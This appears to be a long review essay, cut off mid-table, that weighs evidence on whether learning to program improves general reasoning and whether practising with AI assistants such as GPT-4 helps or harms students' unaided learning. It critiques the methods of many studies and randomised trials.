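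Effects also varied widely around this average. Scherer and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies that the true average effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +1.5. They found few study features that explained the variation. The programming language, the pupils' age and the length of the course, which ranged from 2 to 120 hours, made no clear difference.

The lack of a link between course length and transfer weakens the argument that the early failures were due to too little time. If programming gradually builds general thinking skills, longer courses should build more of them, but Liao and Bright found the largest effects in short courses. Short and long courses may also have differed in their tests and teaching, which could have affected the comparison. Still, the results don't support the idea that the children would have benefited if they had continued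 for longer.

### What the comparison group was doing

The comparison group made more difference than anything else Scherer and colleagues examined. The far-transfer effect averaged 0.15 when that group had trained the tested skill in some other way, and 0.64 when it had not. About 70% of the effects came from comparisons with untreated groups, so the overall figure of 0.47 depends heavily on that mix. With those proportions reversed, the same programming lessons and pupils would have produced a figure of about 0.30, calculated as a simple weighted average.

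Children in "untreated" groups usually still had lessons. One study in the synthesis compared the creativity test scores of pupils who learned Scratch, a language in which children snap together blocks of code, with those of pupils who took their regular lessons. Scherer and colleagues counted the second group as untreated because the regular lessons were not aimed at creativity. In another study, the comparison group was trained in reasoning and the test measured reasoning, so that group counted as active.

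Because they made this judgement separately for each test, a single group could count as active for reasoning and untreated for creativity. The contrast looks very different when they classify whole studies:

| Comparison group | Far transfer, each effect classified separately | Far transfer, each study classified as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.15 (162 effects) | 0.59 (25 studies) |
| Untreated | 0.64 (358 effects) | 0.48 (61 studies) |
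| Active for some tests only | – | 0.32 (16 studies) |

Studies that used only active comparisons did not find smaller effects than the rest. The drop to 0.15 therefore probably comes mostly from the 16 mixed studies, in which programming students clearly outperformed the comparison group on skills that group had not practised, but barely did so on skills it had. That pattern could occur even if programming does improve thinking, because it is hard to outperform a group that has practised the skills being tested.

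So 0.15 is more useful for deciding whether a school should teach programming or spend the same hours on reasoning itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.31, so programming might have a modest advantage or none. The figure is a poor estimate of how programming affects reasoning compared with nothing.

### Missing and extreme results

Published studies had an average effect of 0.60, while dissertations, conference papers and other "grey" literature averaged 0.34. Much of this difference came from ten extreme effects in five studies, though such differences often arise because journals prefer positive results or researchers don't submit disappointing ones. The ten effects ranged from 2.1 to 8.6 SD. Even the smallest would put the average programmer ahead of about 98% of the comparison group, which is hard to believe of a school course. Without these ten, the difference disappeared,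 and the average for far transfer fell from 0.47 to 0.39.

The difference between types of test then became significant too. Across all outcomes, standardised tests gave an average of 0.33, and tests made by researchers or teachers gave 0.49. A home-made test may be more sensitive to what a course taught, but it may also resemble the course so closely that high scores show little about anything else.

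Scherer and colleagues ran several formal checks for missing studies, with conflicting results. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies that failed went unpublished. But a second method, which estimates how many low results are missing, gave an estimate of zero. A third method corrects for significant results having a better chance of publication. Such a correction would normally lower the overall average, but here it raised it from 0.49 to 0.63. They also calculated that it would take 77,765 additional effects to make the overall result non-significant. That makes an average of exactly zero very unlikely, but it doesn't help to decide between 0.2 and 0.5, the range that most of the argument is about.

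### The dispute over far transfer

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training, whose enthusiasts had promised broader mental benefits. They concluded in 2017 that far transfer may not exist. Their meta-analysis of 24 chess studies had found a positive average effect of 0.34, but effects in this literature shrink when the comparison group also does something worthwhile. The average effects of music lessons were already small, at 0.17 for mathematics and −0.07 for reading and writing. In a 2018 paper on video games, Sala, Gobet and a colleague included Logo among the activities that had not produced the hoped-for benefits.

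Scherer and colleagues correctly replied that this verdict on Logo rested on two studies and ignored many positive ones. They also rejected computer scientist Peter Denning's claim that there is no evidence for transfer from programming. The 102 studies of far transfer, which had a clearly positive average effect, are certainly some evidence.

Sala and Gobet also found a positive average for chess, but they still doubted far transfer because of how that average changed under better comparisons. The average of 0.47 for programming does not resolve their doubt by itself, because it falls to 0.15 against groups that trained the same skill. The two sides also disagree partly about what counts as far transfer. Some of the mathematics tests asked about geometric shapes after a course spent drawing them. Scherer and colleagues call this kind of transfer obvious, yet they count it towards the far-transfer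 figure. Sala and Gobet could accept such results and still doubt far transfer.

By 2021, researchers studying programming had become more cautious. In *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code*, Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer (2021) call the evidence promising but say it doesn't support strictly causal conclusions, because many of the studies were not randomised trials. They also write that transfer doesn't happen automatically and that teachers have to aim for it, much as Salomon and Perkins had argued.

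A more recent trial shows how hard that can be even within programming. Chiodini, Sorva and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 145 university students in an introductory course to one of two short tutorials. One used a modern version of the turtle. The other used a graphics tool in which students build a picture by combining finished shapes. Its exercises had the same underlying structure as problems in a later test that weren't about graphics, but the students who used it did little better on the test than those who used the turtle. The session took at most 90 minutes, so the trial can't show what a full course would do. Both groups were learning to program, so it also can't show whether either tutorial was better than none. The result suggests that matching the structure of practice to the test is not enough if students don't notice the match. The Bank Street researchers had seen the same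 problem in a child who used Logo's `repeat` command to print her name over and over but didn't realize that it could also draw a square.

Programming probably improves skills that closely resemble it, especially when someone teaches those skills explicitly. The evidence that it improves thinking in general is much weaker, and nobody has shown that it builds reasoning better than lessons in reasoning do.

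### Seven errors

Studies of programming repeatedly had the same problems. Some exaggerated the benefits of programming, and others could have hidden a real benefit.

1. **Not checking that people learned the skill.** Only 13 of the 105 studies in the synthesis by Scherer and colleagues tested programming itself. Without such a test, a failure to transfer looks exactly like a failure to learn. The Bank Street children, whose low scores on a Logo test Euchner reported, had little to transfer.

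2. **Using an idle comparison group.** In Clements's 1990 trial, the Logo children had 58 hours of lessons in small groups with an adult. The comparison children had 19 hours with writing and drawing software. Extra time and attention could explain part of the Logo group's lead.

3. **Not forming the groups at random.** De Corte and colleagues gave each condition to a single class, so a livelier class or a better teacher could have produced the difference. The bias can run in either direction. In the synthesis, studies without random assignment found larger gains in programming (0.95 against 0.29) but smaller far transfer (0.39 against 0.57), and neither difference was statistically significant.

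4. **Testing something close to the training and calling it general.** A geometry test after a course of turtle drawing is a reasonable test of what the children learned about shapes. It cannot support a claim that Logo improves thinking. Carver's tests with written instructions support a claim about debugging, which is narrower but still useful.

5. **Studying too few people.** Half of the studies in the synthesis had 66 participants or fewer. Two groups of 33 have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 SD, but if the true effect is 0.15, the chance is only about 9%. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power takes roughly 700 people in each group, and the largest study had 416 in total.

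6. **Relying on the results that people chose to publish.** Scherer and colleagues asked researchers and associations for unpublished results and received none. Even their grey literature therefore consists of work that someone decided to write up, and nobody knows what the rest would show.

7. **Crediting or blaming the tool for the teaching around it.** Swan's pupils got different results from the same software depending on how they were taught, and different results from the same lessons depending on whether they used Logo or paper.

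## Do students who practise with AI do worse without it?

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest randomised trials of AI in the classroom, held at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers gave some students GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to use while practising mathematics. All the students then took an exam without it.

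Nearly 1,000 students took part, in about fifty classes across grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through exercises and took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one of the exercises. The exercises and the exam both counted towards their grades.

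Only the help available during the exercises differed:

- Control classes had their textbooks and notes, and no laptops.
- "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT. Hidden instructions told GPT-4 to help the student solve the current problem.
- "GPT Tutor" classes had the same window, but the instructions told GPT-4 to offer hints and never the full solution. They also contained the correct solution, a list of common mistakes and the teachers' advice on how to respond to each.

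In one exercise, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base would usually produce a worked solution. GPT Tutor's instructions included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but told it to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

In the results below, the figures for the AI classes are the control average plus the estimated effect:

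| | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 | Exam effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+48%) | 26.7 (−17%) | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+127%) | 31.7 (−1%) | −0.01 |

The 17% loss with GPT Base is relative and amounts to 5.4 points out of 100. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to −0.04 SD, so the loss could be fairly serious or very small. For GPT Tutor the interval is much narrower, from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD. Unlike the null results from Bank Street, this one rules out large effects, including a large benefit, even though the students' practice marks had more than doubled.

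The students did not notice how the AI had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

The trial avoids several weaknesses of the Logo research. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and Bastani and colleagues then assigned whole classes to the three conditions, using a program that balanced the groups and fitted the timetable. They excluded honours classes from the main analysis because the school does not fill those at random. The trial had about fifty classes, whereas De Corte's Logo study had one per condition, so a single good teacher is unlikely to have produced the result. The uncertainty estimates also account for classmates sharing a teacher. Five class sessions did not go as planned, for example because laptops arrived late,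 but the researchers kept those students in their assigned groups.

The study's weak point is its exam, which students took in the same session as the exercises and on nearly the same problems, so it can't show whether the loss lasted. Soderstrom and Bjork's review gives some reason to expect the gap between the groups to widen over the following weeks. The gap could also have closed if the control students' advantage came from having just rehearsed the method.

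### Hints or correct answers?

GPT Tutor was far more accurate than GPT Base, so its hints may not be the only reason the students who used it were protected. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 exercises, it was right only 51% of the time. It made a logical error in 42% of its answers and an arithmetic error in 8%. GPT Tutor rarely made mistakes because the teachers had supplied the solutions.

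A further analysis helps to separate the two explanations by relating students' marks on each problem to GPT Base's error rate on it. On an exercise that GPT Base always got right, the estimated gain in practice marks from using it is 36 points, compared with 34 for GPT Tutor. Nearly all of the difference between 48% and 127% therefore comes from GPT Base's wrong answers, so the larger figure is not evidence that hints improve practice.

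On the exam, by contrast, the estimated loss is 3.5 points for problems matched to exercises that GPT Base always got right, or about two-thirds of the total loss. Students apparently lost something even when the AI's answers were correct, although the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no loss at all. Bastani and colleagues also found that the loss was no larger on problems where GPT Base's logic had often been wrong, as one would expect if students were copying answers without following the reasoning. Their explanation, that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", is probably right.

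A cleaner test would add a group with hints but no teacher-written solutions, or with correct answers but no hints. Without one, GPT Tutor's result must be credited partly to the teachers who wrote its notes. Swan's Logo trial did have a comparable extra group, pupils who had the same lessons on paper.

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also a poor guide to present assistants, which seldom get school exercises wrong. If the estimates for error-free exercises hold, a student with a plain assistant today would do far better in practice than the GPT Base students did, but would still lose a few points on the exam. This extrapolates from one school, but it suggests that better models won't remove the problem by themselves, and that the gap between how well students seem to be doing and how much they know could grow.

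### A gain when study time is fixed

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received a short introductory text. Some students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account already open on their computer, along with Wikipedia and the library's website. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the library, but not AI. Supervisors watched both groups.

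The students then answered five multiple-choice questions with no aids. Those who had worked without AI averaged 56.3%, and earlier access to AI raised the score by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 SD. A week later everyone came back and took an unannounced second round of tests, with ten more questions and another essay. Nobody had AI this time. The AI group still scored 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, higher on the questions, and its essays were better by 0.24 SD.

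Both later results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the interval for the test score runs from about −0.01 to +0.44 SD. The immediate result reaches the threshold, but students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, by 6 percentage points according to the supervisors and by 10 according to the students themselves. When Contractor and Reyes leave out the students who admitted it, the effect falls to 0.15 SD. Dropping people after random assignment can also create bias, so this figure isn't necessarily better. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller, delayed gain is more trustworthy than the immediate one.

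About 30% of the students who had access to the ChatGPT account did not use it. For those who did, Contractor and Reyes estimate an effect of 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

Both groups spent about 33 of the 35 minutes working. Students with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. Neither group had a reason to stop early, since students couldn't leave, so the experiment measures how much they learn from a given amount of study. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning, because students doing ordinary coursework can use AI to finish sooner.

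The participants were also unusual. They attended a selective college where more than 80% of students already used AI, and they had signed up for a study advertised as being about learning, with prizes that depended partly on their test answers. Less motivated students might have asked ChatGPT for an essay and made no effort to learn.

### Better work without much change in knowledge

Two other experiments found large or clear improvements in what people produced with AI and little change in what they knew afterwards.

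For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business such as a café, with a report attached, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant raised the quality of replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more.

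Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without the assistant. Among the less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. Among the more educated, the difference was 0.07 SD, which could easily be due to chance. So AI had not harmed either group on average.

This is weaker evidence about learning than the size of the sample suggests. The main question was what the root cause had been of the problem participants had just dealt with, so anyone who had read the assistant's diagnosis a few minutes earlier could repeat it. The whole gain came from this question, and AI made no difference to two multiple-choice questions about the case. Cruces and colleagues say only that some of the benefit "carried over", and decline to call it learning because nobody had to solve a new problem. This test was even closer to the practice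 than the Turkish exam was, because the same answer worked for both the practice and the test.

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) describes an experiment in which students worked on essays with ChatGPT or with other support, such as a human expert. According to Fan's review, the 117 participants wrote significantly better essays with ChatGPT, but the researchers detected no difference in how much they learned about the subject or how well they applied it elsewhere. The title refers to a tendency to let the AI plan and check one's work.

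The experiment detected no difference, but it was too small for this result to mean much. With its 117 students split into two equal groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 SD. It had more than two groups, so it could reliably detect only larger effects. Its results are compatible with both the loss in Turkey and the gain at Middlebury.

### A loss when students can stop sooner

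Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, let students decide how long to study. He gave 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. A random half could use ChatGPT. The others could use notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary search engines. Forty-five days later, he invited them all to a session without saying what it was for and gave those who came a 20-question test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

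Of the experiments discussed here, this one has the longest delay and the largest loss. Its most informative result may be that the students with ChatGPT spent less time on the work, 3.2 hours by their own estimates, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. If AI cuts study time by almost half, students could easily learn less overall even if they learn just as much per hour.

When Barcaui adjusts for hours of study, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 6.5. He argues from the remaining gap that AI does harm beyond reducing study time, but the adjustment can't establish this. He randomised ChatGPT use but not study hours, and the two groups' hours hardly overlapped, so the adjusted figure depends on a guess about how ChatGPT users would have done if they had studied much longer than most of them did. The published figures for study time are also inconsistent, because the averages and spreads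 imply a test statistic of about 10.8 but the article reports 4.9.

Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so many questions were about topics a student had at most heard a classmate present. It's hard to see why using ChatGPT for one talk would have such a large effect on questions about the others. Because students weren't tested straight after the talks, we also can't tell whether the ChatGPT group forgot faster, as Barcaui writes, or learned less in the first place. His forgetting curves simply assume that both groups started at 100%.

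Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, in nearly equal numbers from each group. A study of that size has about a 15% chance of detecting a true loss of 0.2 SD, and any estimate large enough to be statistically significant would overstate that loss. Nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI, though any AI use in that group would probably have narrowed the gap. The direction of Barcaui's result is believable, especially given the difference in study time, but the estimate of 0.68 SD is probably too high.

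### Ten years of homework

Outside experiments, students seem to be spending less time on work that AI can do for them. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems on ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The attempts were made between 2015 and 2025 and ranged from grade 5 to college algebra.

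The records don't show who used AI, so Rismanchian and colleagues compared two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. A graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students became weaker, busier or more distracted after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the time they spent on both types should have changed. AI use should mainly have changed the time they spent on word problems.

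In simplified form, their model is

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + *β* × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT)

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer than others, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changes the time spent on all problems in a given three-month period. *β* is the extra change in time spent on word problems for each quarter after ChatGPT's release. For college students, *β* was −0.0284. Over eleven quarters, time on word problems fell to e^(11 × −0.0284), or about 73%, of what it would have been if it had followed the trend in graph problems.

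This is a fall of 27%. The fall was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, and Rismanchian and colleagues found no detectable change in grade 5. On college placement tests, unsupervised students also sped up on word problems, by 12%, but students with a supervisor in the room did not. Better teaching or quicker reading would have sped up both groups. This pattern is difficult to explain unless students were getting outside help, and chatbots are the obvious source.

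The evidence that they also learned less is much more limited. None of the 3.2 million attempts measures learning. The evidence comes from 6,698 answers on supervised placement tests, or about 300 per quarter. The sample is small because ALEKS normally chooses each question based on the student's performance, and Rismanchian and colleagues used only the one question in 30 that it chooses regardless of performance. The students had usually taken the test once before and had been able to practise on the platform since then.

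In these answers, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. A 25% reduction makes the odds 3 to 1, or right 75% of the time. The confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% reduction, so that student would be right between 69% and just under 80% of the time.

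FutureEd's news account, *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, describes the change as a fall from about 80% correct to about 60%, and wrongly equates this with the 25% reduction in odds. A fall that large would cut the odds by more than 60%. Raw averages may have dropped by about 20 percentage points, but the comparison with graph problems supports a loss closer to five.

Even this smaller loss may not be due to AI. Comparing the two types of problem removes any cause that affects both equally, such as a general decline in mathematics. It does not remove causes that affect word problems more:

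- Word problems require reading. Students who took the tests in 2024 and 2025 had been in school during the pandemic, and if their reading suffered more than their ability to handle graphs, they would have done worse on word problems without ever using a chatbot.
- The mix of students may have changed. If colleges whose students struggle with written English began to supervise their tests, perhaps because they were worried about cheating, the supervised scores on word problems would have fallen.
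- Schools may have changed how much time they give to word problems in class.

These possibilities would be easier to judge with a longer record from before ChatGPT, but the answers used to measure learning start only in mid-2020. That leaves about two years of earlier data, all from the pandemic and its aftermath. Rismanchian and colleagues found no sign that word and graph problems were already diverging in those years, but a modest divergence would be hard to detect with so few answers.

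Their main reply to such objections is that on unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85% relative to graph problems. They argue that only AI would explain both this rise and the fall on supervised tests. But the rise and the fall could have separate causes. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher whatever has happened to their knowledge, and weaker reading could lower the supervised scores. The rise is therefore good evidence that students get help on unsupervised tests, but little evidence of why they did worse under supervision.

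Rismanchian and colleagues also acknowledge that the records of study time and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so they cannot check whether the students who hurried through homework were the ones who got test questions wrong. Their study provides strong evidence that AI has changed how students work. It also provides some evidence of an effect on learning, but randomised trials are needed to establish that effect.

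### Why do the results point both ways?

The five experiments differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Task with AI | What the comparison group used | Study time | Test without AI | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Mathematics exercises | Textbook and notes | Fixed session | Same session, similar problems | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Mathematics exercises | Textbook and notes | Fixed session | Same session, similar problems | −0.01 |
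| Contractor and Reyes | Learning a topic and writing an essay | Google, Wikipedia, library | Up to 35 minutes, nearly all used | Same session; one week later | +0.28; +0.21 |
| Barcaui | Preparing a talk | Notes, library, search engines | Free: 3.2 hours with AI, 5.8 without | 45 days later | −0.68 |
| Cruces and colleagues | Solving a business problem | The same report, no assistant | Free: slightly less with AI | Same session, same problem | +0.17 (less educated); +0.07 (more educated) |
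| *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* | Writing an essay | Other kinds of support | – | Knowledge and transfer | Not detectable |

The comparison groups are good by the standards of the programming research, since each worked on the same task as the AI group. Four research teams also registered their plans or hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards, though it doesn't reveal trials that nobody wrote up. The tests are weaker, and none of the experiments can support a claim about reasoning in general. Two tested people within minutes on the same or nearly the same problem, and the only one known to have looked for transfer was too small to find much.

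Chance probably doesn't explain why the Turkey and Middlebury results disagree, because the interval for GPT Base lies entirely below zero and the interval for the first Middlebury test lies entirely above it. The delay before the test doesn't explain it either, since both results come from tests given on the same day as the practice. Only Contractor and Reyes tested the same people twice, and the gain shrank so little between the tests that the change could be due to chance.

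Study time better explains part of the disagreement. Barcaui's students in Brazil and those at Middlebury did similar work, reading about an unfamiliar subject and presenting it, and the comparison groups had similar resources. Students with AI learned more at Middlebury, where AI could not shorten the session. In Brazil, where it could, students with AI studied for far less time and remembered less. The tests and the delays before them also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the ALEKS records.

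Time can't explain the loss in Turkey, where the sessions had a fixed length. The kind of work the AI replaced may matter more. Turkish students without AI had just watched a teacher solve similar problems, and they spent the practice period using the method they would need for the exam. A student who copied an answer missed that practice. Middlebury students without AI spent some of their time looking for information, which the test did not require. The test measured their understanding of the material, and ChatGPT could explain that material directly.

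If this is right, the same assistant should do harm when it takes over the steps that a test requires and help when it takes over something else, as the common-elements account of transfer would predict. The Middlebury essays are a possible exception, because students who could have had ChatGPT write for them wrote somewhat better a week later. However, fewer than a third of them had asked it to draft any text, so most had still practised writing. Students also used the AI in very different ways within each experiment, and none of these trials assigned those uses at random.

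## Does it matter how people use the AI?

Researchers who find that AI harms learning often advise people to ask it for explanations instead of answers. They usually base this advice on comparisons among people who all had the AI. For example, Fan reports that in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who asked the AI for explanations gained most. Those who had it write text for them kept no advantage when they had to work alone.

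The students in such comparisons chose how to use the AI, which makes the results hard to interpret. An experimenter can randomise who gets the AI, but students still decide how to divide the mental work with it. Fan separates this work into planning, producing a solution, monitoring progress, checking and correcting. Researchers can learn little from a log of requests about who did each of these. If two students each ask for a finished proof and only one checks it, researchers using the log would still classify both as answer-seekers.

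Random assignment to the AI group doesn't make the students in that group who ask for explanations comparable to those who ask for answers. A curious student is more likely to ask why a method works, and would probably also have learned more from a textbook. Fan therefore treats the importance of who does the thinking, the student or the AI, as a strong hypothesis that nobody has yet established.

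### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

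On those last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group solved 74%, a difference of 0.45 SD. The AI group also skipped more of them (20% versus 11%).

Much of this gap may come from how Liu and colleagues chose whose results to count. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, who could pass by copying the AI's answers. The AI group therefore kept people who were bad at fractions and would have been excluded from the comparison group.

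If everyone the rule removed had scored zero on the test, the full groups would have averaged about 55% with AI and 54% without, and the gap would have vanished. Zero is too pessimistic, especially for people removed only for failing the attention check. But someone who solves fewer than 3 of 12 practice problems is unlikely to do well on the test, so the true gap was probably well below 17 points.

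Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone took three easy problems before finding out which group they were in, and the researchers excluded people who got none right or failed the attention check, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a sidebar this time, with worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost theirs. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.36. The AI group skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

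The third experiment also found the loss in reading comprehension, so it is not limited to fractions. After practising on five questions about pairs of short texts, 168 people answered three more on their own. Those who had practised with AI got 76% right, compared with 89% for those who had practised without it, a difference of 0.42 SD. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others (answers given in under five seconds counted as skips).

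Some of the drop in correct answers may come from reduced effort. Skipped problems count as wrong, and in all three experiments the extra skipping equals about half of the drop. People who are paid the same whether or not they try may stop trying without losing any ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. If so, that feeling might wear off by the next day, but the experiments can't show whether it does because they tested people within minutes.

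In the second fraction experiment, the instructions encouraged only the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time, which could have made that group more careful for reasons unrelated to AI. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, so part of the test measured whether people could repeat something they had just done. Even so, the three results together are good evidence that an assistant that readily gives answers lowers people's unaided performance immediately afterwards.

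### The people who ignored the AI

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it. The scores below are the percentage of problems solved, and the first-test figures follow from the published changes between tests:

| | People | Easy problems beforehand | Final problems, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% |
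| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 78% | 89% |
| Comparison group | 277 | 76% | 77% |

Liu and colleagues say that the harm is concentrated among people who asked for answers, but warn that this pattern is not necessarily causal. The third row shows why that warning matters. The people who ignored the AI practised in much the same way as the comparison group, yet scored 12 points higher. They didn't use the assistant, so it can hardly have caused their higher scores. More likely, people who turn down the AI's answers are more able or more determined than average. Only 37 people ignored the AI, so chance may have contributed to the difference, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

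The people who ignored the AI led by only two points on the easy problems beforehand, so those problems did not reveal this advantage. Three one-step fraction problems can't measure how hard someone will work on longer ones. For the same reason, similar scores beforehand don't show that answer-seekers and hint-seekers were alike in the ways that mattered.

Random assignment does allow an estimate of the average effect on people who used the AI. The comparison group should contain about the same share of people who would have ignored it. If they averaged 89%, like the people who ignored the AI when they had it, the rest of the comparison group averaged about 75%. The 271 people who used the AI averaged 68%, so using it lowered their scores by about 7 points.

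The experiment cannot show how that loss divides between the two kinds of user. These are two invented possibilities, both consistent with the observed averages:

| | Score without AI, if both kinds were alike | Effect of AI | Score without AI, if hint-seekers were stronger | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-seekers (scored 65%) | 75% | −10 points | 71% | −6 points |
| Hint-seekers (scored 76%) | 75% | +1 point | 85% | −9 points |

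The usual advice is right in the first case, but in the second, asking for hints did more harm than asking for answers. The first seems more plausible because the hint-seekers did slightly worse than the others on the easy problems beforehand. But those problems did not show the advantage of the people who ignored the AI, so they are weak grounds for ruling out the second.

### Learning a new programming library

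Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people with more reason to care about the skill. They randomly assigned 52 software developers to work with or without AI while learning Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. The AI group had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

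The AI group scored 0.74 SD lower. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, which is in percentage points, unlike the relative 17% exam loss in Turkey. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude and where Tamkin works, gives the developers' averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. In relative terms, that is a loss of about a quarter. (The raw difference in the paper, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, comes to slightly less, about 15 percentage points.)

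The AI group scored lower on the quiz and finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a time difference that could be due to chance. The time saving might have been larger without the time limit, since 4 of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, so they had practised what those questions tested.

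The sample is small, so the estimate is uncertain. A pilot with 20 people had found a difference of 1.7 SD, more than twice as large. But Shen and Tamkin checked whether people in the group without AI used it anyway, which many online studies don't do. In two earlier pilots, 35% and about 25% of that group had used it, so for the main study the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and watched recordings of participants' screens. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use other AI tools. If some people in the comparison group used them anyway, including on the test, that group's scores would be too high and the apparent harm too large.

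Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns:

| What the developer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
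| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much like the developers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This doesn't show that thoughtful use does no harm, because it compares a self-selected half of the AI group with the whole comparison group, both its stronger and weaker developers. The right benchmark would be the people in the comparison group who would have used AI thoughtfully, but nobody knows who they were. If they were the higher-scoring half, they would have averaged roughly 84%, and even thoughtful use would have lowered scores by about 15 points.

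Developers in the first and fourth rows all had the AI write their code, but those who then asked questions about it scored more than twice as high. This suggests that people can still learn after asking the AI for an answer, though one row has only two people and the other has four. Anthropic states that this part of the study does not establish a causal link between how people used the AI and how much they learned.

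### Charging for help

An experimenter can separate the effect of using AI from the kind of person who uses it by randomising something that influences people's choices. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomised the number of points deducted for getting help. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked without help in the opening and final rounds. In between, people in two of the three groups could press a button that revealed the position of one randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned a point, and each press lost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

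Because a random draw set the price, the two groups with the button should have been equally able and determined on average. If people who pay less ask for more help and then improve less, the extra help is the likely cause. This reasoning works only if the price affects learning solely by changing how much help people request.

The groups differed in the expected direction:

| | Requests per person | Rise in correct objects per minute, first to final round | Seconds per puzzle, final round |
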